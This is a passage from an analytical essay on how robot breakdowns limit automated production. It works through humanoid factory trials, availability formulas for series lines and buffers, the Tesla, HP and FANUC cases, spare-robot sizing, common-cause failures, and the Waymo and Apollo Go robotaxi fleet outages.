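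Neither robot is reported to have broken. Better software might have helped the cleaner, but a new motor would not have, which supports Cotra's view that AI holds humanoids back more than their bodies do. The trial is weak evidence about the bodies, however, because each robot completed only about seven tasks an hour, excluding greetings, far fewer than on the tablet line. It is also unclear, as TechSpot points out, whether the robots needed charging breaks, maintenance or human help. No human manager was in the shop from 10 p.m. to about 7 a.m., but technical experts were part of the event.

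Xiaomi has published similar results from its electric car factory. In March 2026, two of its humanoids completed about 90% of their tasks in a three-hour trial, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026). TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports that the rate had reached 98% for some tasks by July. In November, the robots worked their first eight-hour shift, sorting side covers for car consoles, and met the day's production requirement, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026).

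Xiaomi claims that the robots corrected their own errors during the shift and needed no human intervention, but Maxam (2026) notes in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* that the company gave neither the number of parts sorted nor the success rate. Two humanoids took part, alongside wheeled robots, and reportedly charged after about three hours and again after six. After the spring trial, eWEEK had already asked, in *Xiaomi Puts Humanoid Robots on a Factory Clock*, for uptime and the number of times operators stepped in. Xiaomi's claim of no interventions provides the second figure for one shift, but uptime is still unknown.

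Also in November, Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model and reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

A success rate is a share of attempts and availability is a share of time, so neither can be used in place of the other. A robot that fails one attempt in 25 but tries again within seconds loses little time, while one that succeeds 99.99% of the time could break down once and wait two weeks for a part. Success rates do affect how often someone may have to step in. At AGIBOT's pace of one operation every 19 or 20 seconds, a 96% success rate would mean a failed attempt every eight minutes, and a 99.99% rate would mean one every 54 hours. One person could look after many robots with the higher rate, but very few with the lower rate unless those robots could usually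 recover by themselves.

The one-third rule makes it possible to compare what the trials show about hardware. The last column below generously assumes that a robot did not break if nobody reported that it had:

| Trial | Robot-hours | Hardware failures reported | Lowest plausible MTBF in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW | 1,250 | "Minimal" | At most 260 |
| AGIBOT, tablets, June 2026 | 210–350 | None | 70–117 |
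| Figure 03, packages | 200 | None | 67 |
| AGIBOT, shop | Up to 144 | None | Up to 48 |
| Xiaomi, eight-hour shift | Up to 16 | None | Up to 5 |

At BMW, the forearm must have failed at least once. One failure raises the divisor from 3 to about 4.7, which gives a limit of about 260 hours, and each further failure lowers the limit. Even five failures in 1,250 hours would give a limit of 119 hours, higher than the limit for the failure-free package run. Figure could therefore provide better evidence of reliability by publishing its failure count at BMW than by livestreaming another week without a failure.

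None of these limits comes close to the 5,200 hours that the worst Malaysian paint robot averaged between failures. The trials are far too short to show whether humanoids are less reliable than that robot.

### How long hands last

Humanoids do break under harder use. In August 2026, robots preparing for events in Beijing lost control, crashed into barriers and broke at the waist, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026). Those accidents involved running rather than factory work, and we can't calculate a failure rate from them without knowing the hours of use.

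Hands are a more immediate problem for robots at work. In *人形机器人的寿命短板*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 彭 (2026) quotes a robot company manager, under a pseudonym, who said that hands the company had bought broke after lifting 5-kilogram objects about 50 times. The manager considered this forgivable at less than 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) a pair, but said that industrial hands should last at least 10,000 uses. The supplier, Inspire Robots, called the case unrepresentative and said its hands had lasted up to a million cycles in tests under load. It had shipped more than 10,000 hands the previous year, so one customer's complaint is weak evidence about the typical hand. The laboratory tests may also be a poor guide to how long the hands last when lifting boxes.

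Dong Qinpeng, who leads humanoid development at the warehouse-robot maker Geek+, says that a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day and that hands from leading suppliers last 300,000 to 500,000. The hands would therefore wear out in one to two months, and Dong says this applies even to simpler hands with few independently moving joints. Two-fingered grippers last long enough but can't pick up the full variety of goods in a warehouse. Geek+ chose three fingers as a compromise, partly because this left more room for durable motors and cables.

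Figure's package run, in which no hand failed, was too short to reveal this kind of wear. If its three robots shared the work equally, each handled about 83,000 packages. Even if each robot had used one hand for all its grasping, that hand would have reached only 17–28% of the life that Dong describes. Figure 03's hands have a different design and could last longer or shorter than that, and the run can't show which.

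A robot that wore out one hand a month would lose only about 0.02% of its hours to replacements if each took ten minutes. Supplying and fitting the hands would be a greater burden. A million warehouse robots that each wore out one hand every one to two months would need 6 to 12 million new hands a year, and that number would double each time the fleet did. At ten minutes each, fitting them would take 1 to 2 million hours of labour a year, or 500 to 1,000 full-time workers. That is a small workforce for a million robots, but it would grow quickly if hands failed after 50 lifts or if each replacement meant sending the robot back to its maker.

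## Whether stops compound when every step is done by robots

The average cell in Sickler's figures works 88% of the time, but a line of such cells can produce for less of the time than that. Factories usually arrange cells in series, where each step needs the output of the one before, so one stopped cell can stop all the others. The loss depends mainly on how quickly someone restarts the stopped cell and how many unfinished parts the factory keeps between steps as buffers.

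### Ten cells in a row

Suppose ten cells pass parts down a line with no buffers between them, so when one stops, the other nine wait. In the MIT lecture *Single-part-type, multiple stage systems*, Gershwin (2016) derives the output of such a line from a formula by the operations researcher John Buzacott.

Say the line runs for a total of U hours. In that time, each station fails U/MTBF times, and each failure stops the whole line for one MTTR. If stations cannot fail while idle, the stops never overlap, so the total time that passes is

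T = U × (1 + sum of MTTR/MTBF over all stations)

The line therefore runs for this share of the time:

U / T = 1 / (1 + sum of MTTR/MTBF over all stations)

For a cell with 88% availability, MTTR/MTBF is 0.12/0.88, or 0.136. The ratios for ten such cells add up to 1.36, so the line runs 1/(1 + 1.36) of the time, or 42%. With 20 cells, it would run 27% of the time.

If cells can also fail while they wait, for instance because a controller crashes, the line runs only when all ten are in working order at once. The chance of that is 0.88 to the tenth power, or 28%. Jams and dropped parts happen only while a cell is running, so 42% is the better estimate for most lines.

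With unlimited buffers, every cell always has parts to work on and somewhere to put them, so the line produces at the rate of its worst station, which here is 88%.

| Ten cells, each available 88% of the time | Output as a share of full speed |
|---|---|
| No buffers, cells can fail while idle | 28% |
| No buffers, cells fail only while working | 42% |
| Unlimited buffers | 88% |

Broken arms contribute little to this loss. The worst of the Malaysian paint robots was available 99.41% of the time, and a line of ten stations that reliable, without buffers, would still produce 94% of full output. But a line of ten robots like Lee's, with the bad elbow, would run only 9% of the time if each repair took a week at the factory, and 81% if each took four hours on the spot.

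### How large a buffer has to be

Suppose two cells each handle one part a minute, and the buffer between them has room for 24 parts and currently holds 12. If the upstream cell stops, the downstream cell can work for 12 minutes before it runs out of parts, or is "starved". If the downstream cell stops instead, the upstream cell can work for 12 minutes before the buffer is full and it is "blocked". A stop of 12 minutes or more therefore leaves the buffer empty or full. Because both cells work at the same speed, the buffer stays that way until the other cell stops, and it offers no protection if the same cell fails again first.

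Engineers can solve the two-cell case exactly. Suppose the cells are identical and their running and repair times vary randomly around the averages. If x is each cell's MTTR/MTBF and n is the buffer's capacity measured in average repair times, one of the models in Gershwin's lecture gives

output = (2 + n(1 + x)) / (2(1 + 2x) + n(1 + x)²)

For two cells with 88% availability and an average stop of 12 minutes, the results are:

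| Buffer capacity | Output | Share of the avoidable loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 0% |
| 12 minutes of parts | 81.7% | 34% |
| 24 minutes | 83.3% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 85.3% | 72% |
| 2 hours | 86.4% | 84% |
| Unlimited | 88.0% | 100% |

A buffer that covers one average repair recovers only a third of the loss. In this model, 37% of repairs last longer than average, and the buffer is often already empty or full when a stop begins. A buffer therefore must hold several repairs' worth of parts to help much.

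There is no simple formula for ten cells with limited buffers. Gershwin (2010) calculates in *Transfer Lines* that a line of 20 machines with room for ten parts between neighboring machines has about 6.4 × 10²⁵ possible states. Engineers simulate such lines or approximate them by breaking them into overlapping pairs of machines.

Buffers work much better against jams than against breakdowns. At one part a minute, a buffer needs 24 parts to cover two average 12-minute stops, but 1,860 to cover a 31-hour repair like those of the worst paint robot. For long stops, a reserve machine that can take over from a failed station may be cheaper than a buffer. *Productivity of Synchronized Serial Production Lines with Flexible Reserve Capacity* (2023) models this arrangement.

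### Two companies that used the mathematics

In 1993, Hewlett-Packard was installing a $25 million automated system in a new printer factory, with 100 steps and essentially no buffers (Gershwin, 2018, *Manufacturing Systems Overview*). Its engineers expected to make about 370,000 printers a month, based on estimates that each machine would work about 99% of the time and take nine seconds per operation. Data from the first two machines showed that they were less reliable than that and often slower, so the factory would have made only about 125,000 a month.

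By the formula for a line without buffers, a line of 100 steps that each work 99% of the time runs only half the time. If each step works 98% of the time, the line runs a third of the time. A shortfall of one percentage point per machine, too small to notice at any single station, could therefore have reduced the factory's remaining output by a third.

Hewlett-Packard could not add workers or redesign the machines in time, so it added buffers that held about 30 minutes of parts, a few times the average repair time. Capacity rose to over 250,000 printers a month, about halfway from the forecast of 125,000 to the original plan. The change cost about $1.4 million, or 6% of the original investment. The 125,000 was a forecast, not actual production, but the case is good evidence that a factory can recover much of the capacity lost to stops without more reliable machines.

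General Motors applied similar methods on a much larger scale. In the late 1980s, it began a project to predict and increase the output of its production lines. Its researchers developed algorithms to estimate output, find bottlenecks and decide where to put buffers. The company also installed systems to collect plant-floor data in real time, and it set common procedures for making improvements. *General Motors Increases Its Production Throughput* (Alden et al., 2006) reports that the project increased revenue and saved over $2.1 billion in more than 30 vehicle plants across ten countries.

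The total covers every improvement the project led to, including repairs to bottleneck machines, which would have helped even in a line with unlimited buffers. So it is evidence that stops in series lines are expensive and that companies can reduce them, but it doesn't show how much of the loss came from compounding. These plants also had people on every line.

### Tesla's Model 3

In April 2018, Elon Musk wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake", as Korosec reported in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'* (2018). Tesla was struggling to make its Model 3, the first car it had tried to mass-produce. Breakdowns were only part of the trouble, though the episode is often cited as an example of robots failing to replace people.

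The longest delay came from a line that packed battery cells into modules. Tesla's *TSLA Update Letter 2017 3Q* (2017) calls this line the primary constraint on production and says the company had to take over and redesign two of its four zones. In Tesla's *TSLA Q3 2017 Earnings Call* (2017), Musk blamed a subcontractor for the worst zone, where Tesla had to rewrite all the software and redo many mechanical and electrical parts. The line had never worked as intended because of its design, and motors that failed less often would not have fixed that.

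Tesla also built a robot, nicknamed the "fluffer bot", to place fibreglass mats on top of battery packs. In Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Musk said that it often failed to pick up the mat or put it in a random place, which kept stopping the line. The company then tested a car without the mat and found no difference in cabin noise, so the step was unnecessary. Removing a step takes its MTTR/MTBF out of the sum in the formula, because that step can no longer stop the line.

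The clearest case of compounding was in general assembly, where the factory adds components to the painted body. Tesla (2018) told shareholders after the second quarter that the main assembly line relied on hundreds of robotic lifters to bring components to it. The lifters' "relatively high downtime" and close spacing made it much harder to increase production. If the line had needed 200 lifters at once and had no buffers, each would have had to be available 99.94% of the time to keep the line running 90% of the time. If each had been available 99.5% of the time, the line would have run only half the time.

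Tesla built another, simpler assembly line to reach its target of 5,000 cars a week. It also removed what Musk called a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts," according to BloombergQuint's *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3*. Musk didn't say whether the belts broke down or were badly designed.

Tesla did not publish its hours of downtime, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much of the delay came from breakdowns. But the battery module line was the main bottleneck for months, so design and integration probably caused more of the delay than breakdowns. After the first quarter, Tesla (2018) admitted to "too much automation too quickly" but named only a few areas where it had cut back: portions of the battery module line, part of the system that moved materials, and two steps of general assembly. Welding, painting and most other processes remained highly automated.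 By the summer, the company expected the line with the troublesome lifters to reach 5,000 cars a week "very soon".

An industrial explosion would therefore be most exposed to this problem on new lines, since so much of its capacity would be new. Copies of a working line should start up faster than Tesla's did, since they can use the original's corrected software and layout, but every new product or process would still need a first line.

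### What people do when a station stops

When automation failed at Tesla, people took over some of the steps, and production continued to rise. Workers on ordinary lines do the same on a smaller scale. They free a jammed part, push a misplaced one into position, carry parts past a stopped station or do its work by hand until a technician arrives. In each case, parts start moving again before anyone finds the cause of the fault.

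In a line without buffers, output depends heavily on how soon parts start moving again after a stop. If the ten cells each stop every 87 minutes and parts start moving again after 12 minutes, the line produces 42% of full output. At the same failure rate, output would be 81% if a worker could get parts moving in two minutes by doing the step by hand at normal speed, and 17% if help took half an hour longer than it does now.

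People also stop lines deliberately. At General Motors, any worker could pull a cord to halt the conveyor when something went wrong, according to WardsAuto's *Getting It Right*. The manager of the company's Detroit-Hamtramck plant ran the conveyor fast enough to build 73 cars an hour when 70 were required, which left about two and a half minutes an hour for such stops. Extra speed protects output much as a buffer does, but a line already running at its limit can't go faster to make up for stops.

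Binder's growth rates, which rest partly on surveys of staffed plants, don't include any additional loss from removing the staff. A humanoid that could do the work of any station for a few minutes would prevent most of that loss, even if it couldn't repair anything. But robots that have to be trained separately for each task aren't versatile enough to take over at short notice.

### Factories with nobody on the floor

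Some factories already run for long periods without people on the floor, which engineers call "lights-out" manufacturing. The best-known belong to FANUC, which uses its own robots to build more robots. A 2017 magazine feature, quoted by Hot Air (2017), describes the robots working around the clock and stopping only when storage is full, which is blocking on the scale of a whole factory. If that is literally true, shipping limited output more than breakdowns did, but a journalist's visit is weaker evidence than a log of stops.

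FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* describes robot cells that can machine metal parts unattended through nights and weekends. Robots also make servo amplifiers, the electronics that drive the motors, from circuit board to final test. But workers and collaborative robots still work together to assemble heavy units of some machines and spindles, the rotating shafts that hold a machine tool's cutters.

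Machining is easier to leave unattended partly because many cells can work in parallel. For example, ten cells might each stop once every 500 hours on average and run through a 60-hour weekend when nobody can restart them. If they work in parallel, a stopped cell loses only its own output, and the ten average 94% of full output. If they form a line without buffers, the first stop ends production until Monday, and average output falls to 58%.

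Other unattended plants follow the same pattern. The Chinese state media report *「ダークファクトリー」を訪ねて AIが支える中国の24時間連続スマート製造* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes a plant with almost nobody in sight at ten in the evening, where driverless carts carried parts to more than ten large machining centres. In *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, Singh (2026) finds the most convincing results in plants that make large numbers of a few products. A change in the product mix, or one fixture that drifts out of position, can still cause trouble.

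FANUC's sheet metal factory shows how long it can take to reduce stops in connected steps. The factory makes cabinets for robot controllers, and robots cut, bend, weld and paint the metal. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* recounts that the first building, opened in 2000, had minor stoppages and inefficient handling of parts. In the second, opened in 2011, engineers changed the layout, added buffers and gave the robots built-in cameras, which made them much more reliable. Starting in 2022, the company renewed the first building, replacing some cables with wireless devices and automating the cleaning of dies, the tools that shape the metal.

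After more than two decades, the stated aim was still to run for long hours with "minimal staff". FANUC's account shows that one of the most experienced robot makers needed years of changes to the whole factory, and that the flow of parts mattered as much as the robots. It gives no figures for stops, so we can't tell how much each change helped. Kusuda (2008) similarly argues in *Direct input and output system* that reports on FANUC's unmanned factories concentrated on intelligent robots and overlooked the system for moving materials that made the factories possible.

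FANUC's lines can run unattended for up to 30 days, according to Industrial Automation India, but they still need people for preventive maintenance, programming and supervision. The average cell in Sickler's figures would stop about 440 times in 30 days, so FANUC's lines must stop far less often or recover from most stops by themselves. Either would be good evidence that stops don't have to compound. However, the 30-day figure does not cover how much output the lines lose in that time or how much work is waiting when the staff return.

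Zitz (2026), in *Automation And Robotics Will Not Solve Your Workforce Problem*, expects automation to shift demand from machine operators to skilled technicians and trainers. That fits FANUC's experience and Lee's prediction that people will keep doing the last part of the job. But needing a technician who can come next week limits a line's output much less than needing an operator there every hour.

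### From one line to a supply network

A robot factory can also stop because one of its suppliers has stopped. Gershwin describes an assembly system as a tree whose branches may bring together thousands of parts, and assembly can't begin until the last part arrives. If a robot needs 100 parts, each from a single plant that works 99% of the time, all 100 plants will be working only 37% of the time, so without stocks of parts, final assembly would be stopped for most of the year.

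Parallel plants largely keep stops from compounding. If every component came from two plants that failed independently, and either could meet the whole demand, there would be a 99% chance that every component had a working supplier. Owners would rarely need to build twice the capacity, because a stock of components can cover most stops more cheaply. A network of many smaller plants also loses only a small part of its output when one stops.

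Stocks slow growth a little because they tie up capital. In the invented one-industry economy that grows at 50% a year, holding a month's output in stock would lower growth to 46%, a much smaller loss than if factories stood idle half the time. Companies still have reasons to keep stocks small. On Tesla's 2018 call, Musk called reducing unfinished stock one of the keys to using capital efficiently, and the company worked to align its shops' shifts so they would need less of it.

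Spare parts link the production steps even when each step has parallel plants. Robots in steelworks, bearing plants and motor plants may all need the same replacement motors, and the motor plants need steel and bearings. FANUC already has a small version of this loop at its site, where it makes motors and amplifiers in automated factories and assembles robots.

Suppose each robot runs continuously and needs a new motor every 1,000 hours. If motor production stopped for two weeks and everyone held one week's stock, about 15% of robots would be waiting for a motor by the end of the second week. Some of those idle robots would normally work in the plants that supply the motor makers, which would slow the recovery.

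Rapid growth provides a reserve against this. If each robot contained 30 motors, it would need about nine replacements a year. For each existing robot, a fleet that doubled every year would also need about 21 motors a year to build new ones, so repairs would take only about 30% of the motors produced. A shortage would delay growth, but if owners stopped building robots, motor production could fall by 70% and the existing fleet could keep working, as long as someone fitted the replacements.

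A flaw in the motor's design is harder to guard against, because parallel plants would all make the same faulty motor and the stocks would contain it too. Robot makers could limit the damage by using motors of different designs, especially in the plants that make motors, but this would require more kinds of spare parts and smaller production runs.

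## What spare robots can and cannot cover

An owner who can't make robots fail less often can buy more than the work requires. These spares cover breakdowns that happen one at a time very well, but they are almost useless when a single cause stops every robot of the same kind.

### How many spares a fleet needs

Suppose a job needs 100 working robots, any robot can do any part of it, and each is available 90% of the time. An owner with 111 robots would have 100 working on average, but fewer than 100 a little under half the time. The owner would need 117 robots for a 95% chance of having at least 100 working, or 224 if each were available only half the time, like Lee's robot, which spends every second week at the factory.

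If failures are independent, the number of working robots in a fleet of N typically varies around its average by √(N × A × (1 − A)), where A is the availability of each robot. For a job that needs K robots, the fleet must therefore have about

N ≈ K/A + 1.64 × √(K × (1 − A)) / A

The first term covers the average number of breakdowns and the second covers bad luck. A job 100 times as large needs 100 times as many robots to cover the average, but only ten times the margin for bad luck. As a percentage of the number needed to cover the average, that margin almost disappears:

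| Working robots needed | Fleet at 90% availability | Margin for bad luck | Fleet at 50% availability | Margin for bad luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 17% | 28 | 40% |
| 100 | 117 | 5% | 224 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1,130 | 1.7% | 2,074 | 3.7% |
| 10,000 | 11,169 | 0.5% | 20,233 | 1.2% |

The robots have to be close enough to share the work. If the 100 jobs are spread over ten distant mines, each mine needs its own reserve. For a 95% chance that all ten have enough robots, each mine needs 15 robots, or 150 in total instead of 117. Even so, robots are such a small part of the capital in Binder's model that a reserve this large would barely slow growth.

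### Arms that stay put and robots that can walk in

A robot arm bolted down at one station can't replace a failed arm at another. If 100 stations must all run at once and each arm is available 90% of the time, putting two arms at every station gives only a 37% chance that all 100 are running. Passing 95% takes four arms per station, or 400 in total. Mobile robots with the same availability could move between stations, so 117 would be enough.

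Real arms are much more reliable than this. If every arm were like the worst of the Malaysian paint robots, which was available 99.41% of the time, one backup per station would keep all 100 stations running 99.7% of the time. But 102 equally reliable mobile robots would be enough to do so more than 95% of the time.

A spare general-purpose robot that can walk to a station also lets work resume before the broken robot is repaired. If the spare takes over within five minutes of a weekly breakdown, the station loses at most 0.05% of its time. Figure's robots have already relieved one another at the conveyor, though they did so to recharge rather than because of breakdowns.

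A spare robot must be able to do the same job and have the right tool, and somebody has to move the broken robot out of the way. The spare also helps only if the original robot caused the stop. In Sickler's figures, about 80% of stops came from conveyors, sensors and other equipment, and replacing the robot would not clear a jammed conveyor.

Spare parts can do the same job as spare robots if the robots can install them. Stancliff and colleagues compared the two approaches for a mission in which two robots must both survive six days of driving on Mars. Adding a third robot would raise the chance that at least two survived from 99.7% to 99.9992%. Two robots that could repair each other, with one spare module, would reach 99.9994%. They preferred the module because sending another robot to Mars would cost about $100 million. Where transport is cheap, as it usually is on Earth, they thought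 the costs might be similar, and spare robots avoid the technical risk of relying on robotic repair. The calculation overstates the benefit of the spare module because it assumes that one module can replace any part that fails.

### Duplicate parts inside a robot

Designers can also build the reserve into each robot. An arm needs six joints to place a tool at any position and angle within its reach. With a seventh, it can often keep working if one joint locks. But if each joint runs for 60,000 hours between failures, a six-joint arm has a joint failure every 10,000 hours and a seven-joint arm has one about every 8,600. The extra joint therefore adds to the repair work, and it reduces stops only if the arm can keep working after more than one in seven joint failures.

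Duplicate sensors also reduce stoppages but require more replacements. Suppose a sensor fails every 10,000 hours on average, and a technician replaces it within 100 hours. If a robot has two sensors and can work with either, it stops only if the second fails during those 100 hours, which happens about once every 500,000 hours. However, one of the two fails every 5,000 hours on average, so the fleet uses twice as many replacement sensors. If the two give different readings, the robot may also need a third to work out which is wrong.

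A damaged robot can sometimes keep working at reduced ability. If robots work in parallel, one that runs at half speed during a 48-hour wait for a part still does the equivalent of 24 hours of full-speed work. In a line without buffers, the same robot would halve the output of every station, so a spare should take over. The most valuable thing the damaged robot can still do may then be to walk to the repair bay.

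### When failures are not independent

All of these calculations assume that one failure makes another no more likely. Two cameras on the same robot can both be covered in dust, and 117 robots can all receive the same bad software. To allow for this, reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each unit's failures comes from causes that stop every unit at once, while the rest are independent:

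common-cause failure rate = β / MTBF

independent failure rate = (1 − β) / MTBF

In a fleet of 117 robots with an MTBF of 900 hours and an MTTR of 100 hours, each robot is available 90% of the time. If β is 10%, each robot has an independent failure about every 1,000 hours. Every 9,000 hours, or roughly once a year, all 117 stop together for about four days.

Independent failures would leave fewer than 100 robots working about 2% of the time, and common-cause failures would stop the whole fleet another 1.1% of the time. Buying 13 more robots would cut the shortages from independent failures almost to zero, but no number of spares would reduce the time lost to common-cause failures.

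The 10% figure is invented, and the model is crude because real events often stop only part of a fleet. The difficult step is deciding which units are likely to fail together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the units in such a group usually have a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Robots built to one design and running the same software in the same factory would match on all four.

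### San Francisco's power cut

Robotaxis are the largest fleets of mobile robots with a public record of this kind of failure. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to arrive much faster than usual, replies slowed, and some cars stood at junctions while they waited.

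Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them due to ordinary traffic, and in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed most of it the next day.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that people had to retrieve robotaxis at least 63 times. It also reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The agency says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that seems to be the number of stops, not the number of cars.

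The cars were mostly in working order. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. But the cars all relied on a limited number of human helpers. In an invented example, ten helpers who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive every minute, 25% more than the helpers can answer, the queue grows by five a minute, and after an hour 300 robots are waiting about 15 minutes each. Waymo would not tell the city how many cars it has per remote worker.

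Sending in spare cars would have made the jam worse, and the people trying to clear the streets faced delays too. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Some stalled robotaxis blocked others, according to Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, so somebody may have had to move them in a particular order.

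Something similar happened on a smaller scale on 4 July 2026. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). A robot that normally has plenty of charge can run out when it and all the robots around it are stuck on the same blocked road.

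### When a small failure grounds a whole fleet

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. A traffic police officer quoted by Reuters (2026) said at least 100 cars were affected. Apollo Go had over 1,000 cars in the city by late 2024, according to Caixin Global (2026), so perhaps a tenth of the fleet failed. According to ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a safety rule that makes a car stop where it is. Some passengers were stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, and several drivers ran into the back of stopped robotaxis.

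The next day, Apollo Go suspended its service across the city. It returned only in August, and only in outlying districts, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). Baidu had still not published the exact cause. Four months is about a third of a year, so each car lost about as many hours as if a fault had stopped it for eight hours every day of the year. Most of those cars had probably not failed. Other companies were affected too, because China stopped authorising robotaxis for several months, according to San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*.

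Waymo also had trouble with freeway roadworks. In April and May 2026, some of its cars drove into closed construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 3,871 recalled vehicles and puts the share with the defect at 100%, because they all ran the same driving system. It was Waymo's second recall in just over a month, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). Because of more than a dozen incidents, Waymo had kept its whole fleet off freeways from 19 May to 25 June, although the cars could still use other streets.

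Uniformity also let Waymo fix every car with an update within two weeks. If each car had needed a four-hour mechanical repair instead, the recall would have taken about 15,500 hours of labour, nearly eight years of work for one person.

But the update did not fully solve the problem. In early November, three Waymo cars entered another closed section of freeway, and California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways from 11 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A new part that fails to fix a fault likewise leaves a whole fleet of identical machines with that fault, and fitting the part takes much longer than updating software.

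Factory robots don't share roads with the public, so regulators would have less reason to ground them. But if 100 robots stop and their owner doesn't know why, the owner may still want to keep the others idle until someone finds out, particularly if the fault could damage expensive machinery. Many warehouse and factory robots will also depend on a shared network. For example, the software Agility uses to design and run tasks for fleets of humanoids operates in Amazon's cloud (Corpuz and Bogle, 2026, *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems*). If robots can't finish a task without such a service, a cloud failure could stop them at many sites at once.

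### What the remedies cost

Owners can send an update to a few robots first, and the delay does little harm. Suppose someone with 10,000 robots updates 100 of them and waits a day, during which they run for 2,400 hours in total. If the update makes a robot crash every 1,000 hours on average, there is a 91% chance that at least one crashes before the rest receive it. For a fault that appears once in 100,000 hours, the chance of seeing it in time is only 2%.

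A trial of this kind would not have predicted the queue in San Francisco, because 100 cars asking for help would not have overwhelmed the remote workers. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Some faults appear only at full scale, and a fleet that doubles every year keeps reaching a size that nobody has tested.

Staged changes to hardware take longer. If engineers try a new motor in a few robots for three months before adopting it, a fleet that doubles every year grows by 19% in the meantime, and nearly all the added robots have the old motor. If the old motor is the faulty one, waiting also does harm, because more robots are built with the fault.

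Owners can also mix designs, so that one flaw stops only some of the robots. The table below shows how many robots an owner would need to keep 100 working with 95% probability while all robots of one design were out of action, assuming 90% availability for the rest. But each design would accumulate fewer operating hours, so engineers would learn about its faults more slowly. The last column estimates this effect using Duane's growth model with a slope of 0.4, assuming that lessons from one design don't help the others.

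| Designs, in equal numbers | Robots needed | MTBF compared with a single design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No number is enough | 100% |
| 2 | 234 | 76% |
| 4 | 156 | 57% |
| 10 | 130 | 40% |

The lower MTBF offsets some of the benefit. With four designs, availability would fall from 90% to 84% if repairs still took 100 hours, and the owner would need about 170 robots instead of 156. Because of these drawbacks, owners may prefer to mix designs only in the plants that make motors and other spares. Even there, all four designs would stop at once if they relied on the same power supply or cloud service and it failed.

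Local control deals with a lost network more directly. A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, requires a self-driving system to handle the situation by itself when communication is unstable or remote help fails, according to ifeng. Each robot would need enough computing power on board, even if a data centre could normally do the work more cheaply. The larger drawback may be safety, because a robot that no longer waits for confirmation will sometimes go ahead when it should have waited. After the power cut, Waymo chose a compromise. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and reduces requests, and a sudden rise in requests alerts its staff. In a factory without people, a wrong decision would endanger only machines, so owners could let robots proceed in more cases than a robotaxi company can.

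## What self-diagnosis and failure prediction can recover

The robot that stopped at 2 a.m. stood idle for four hours before a technician noticed it and another two days before a part arrived, though the repair took only three hours. An automatic alert could have eliminated the four-hour delay, but eliminating the two-day delay would have required a warning two days before the robot stopped. Software for industrial arms can already provide some warnings of this kind, and people have begun using AI models to look for the causes of failures.

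### The steps of a repair

When a robot fails, someone has to notice, find the cause, wait for a repairer and a part, replace the part, then recalibrate and test the robot. Diagnosis shortens the first two steps. It can also shorten the wait by preventing people from ordering the wrong part, but it doesn't speed up the replacement or the tests.

In this invented example, finding the cause takes two hours and the part takes a day to arrive:

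| Step | Hours today | Hours with diagnosis in six minutes | Hours with a warning beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Finding the cause | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Waiting for the part | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Replacing it | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recalibrating and testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30.5 | 28.6 | 4 |

Faster diagnosis shortens the stop by only 6%, because the part still takes a day to arrive. If the part were on the shelf, the same improvement would shorten the stop by 29%, from 6.5 hours to 4.6. A warning before the failure helps far more, because the owner can order the part while the robot is still working. For a robot with an MTBF of 1,000 hours, availability is 97.0% today, 97.2% with faster diagnosis and 99.6% with a warning.

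### How to predict a failure in a robot arm

Prediction works when damage builds up gradually and changes something a sensor can measure. Friction in a worn reducer makes the motor draw more current for the same movement, and some of the extra energy heats the joint. A damaged bearing vibrates whenever a ball rolls over the damaged spot. Worn gear teeth leave play in the joint, so the arm stops slightly away from where the controller sent it.

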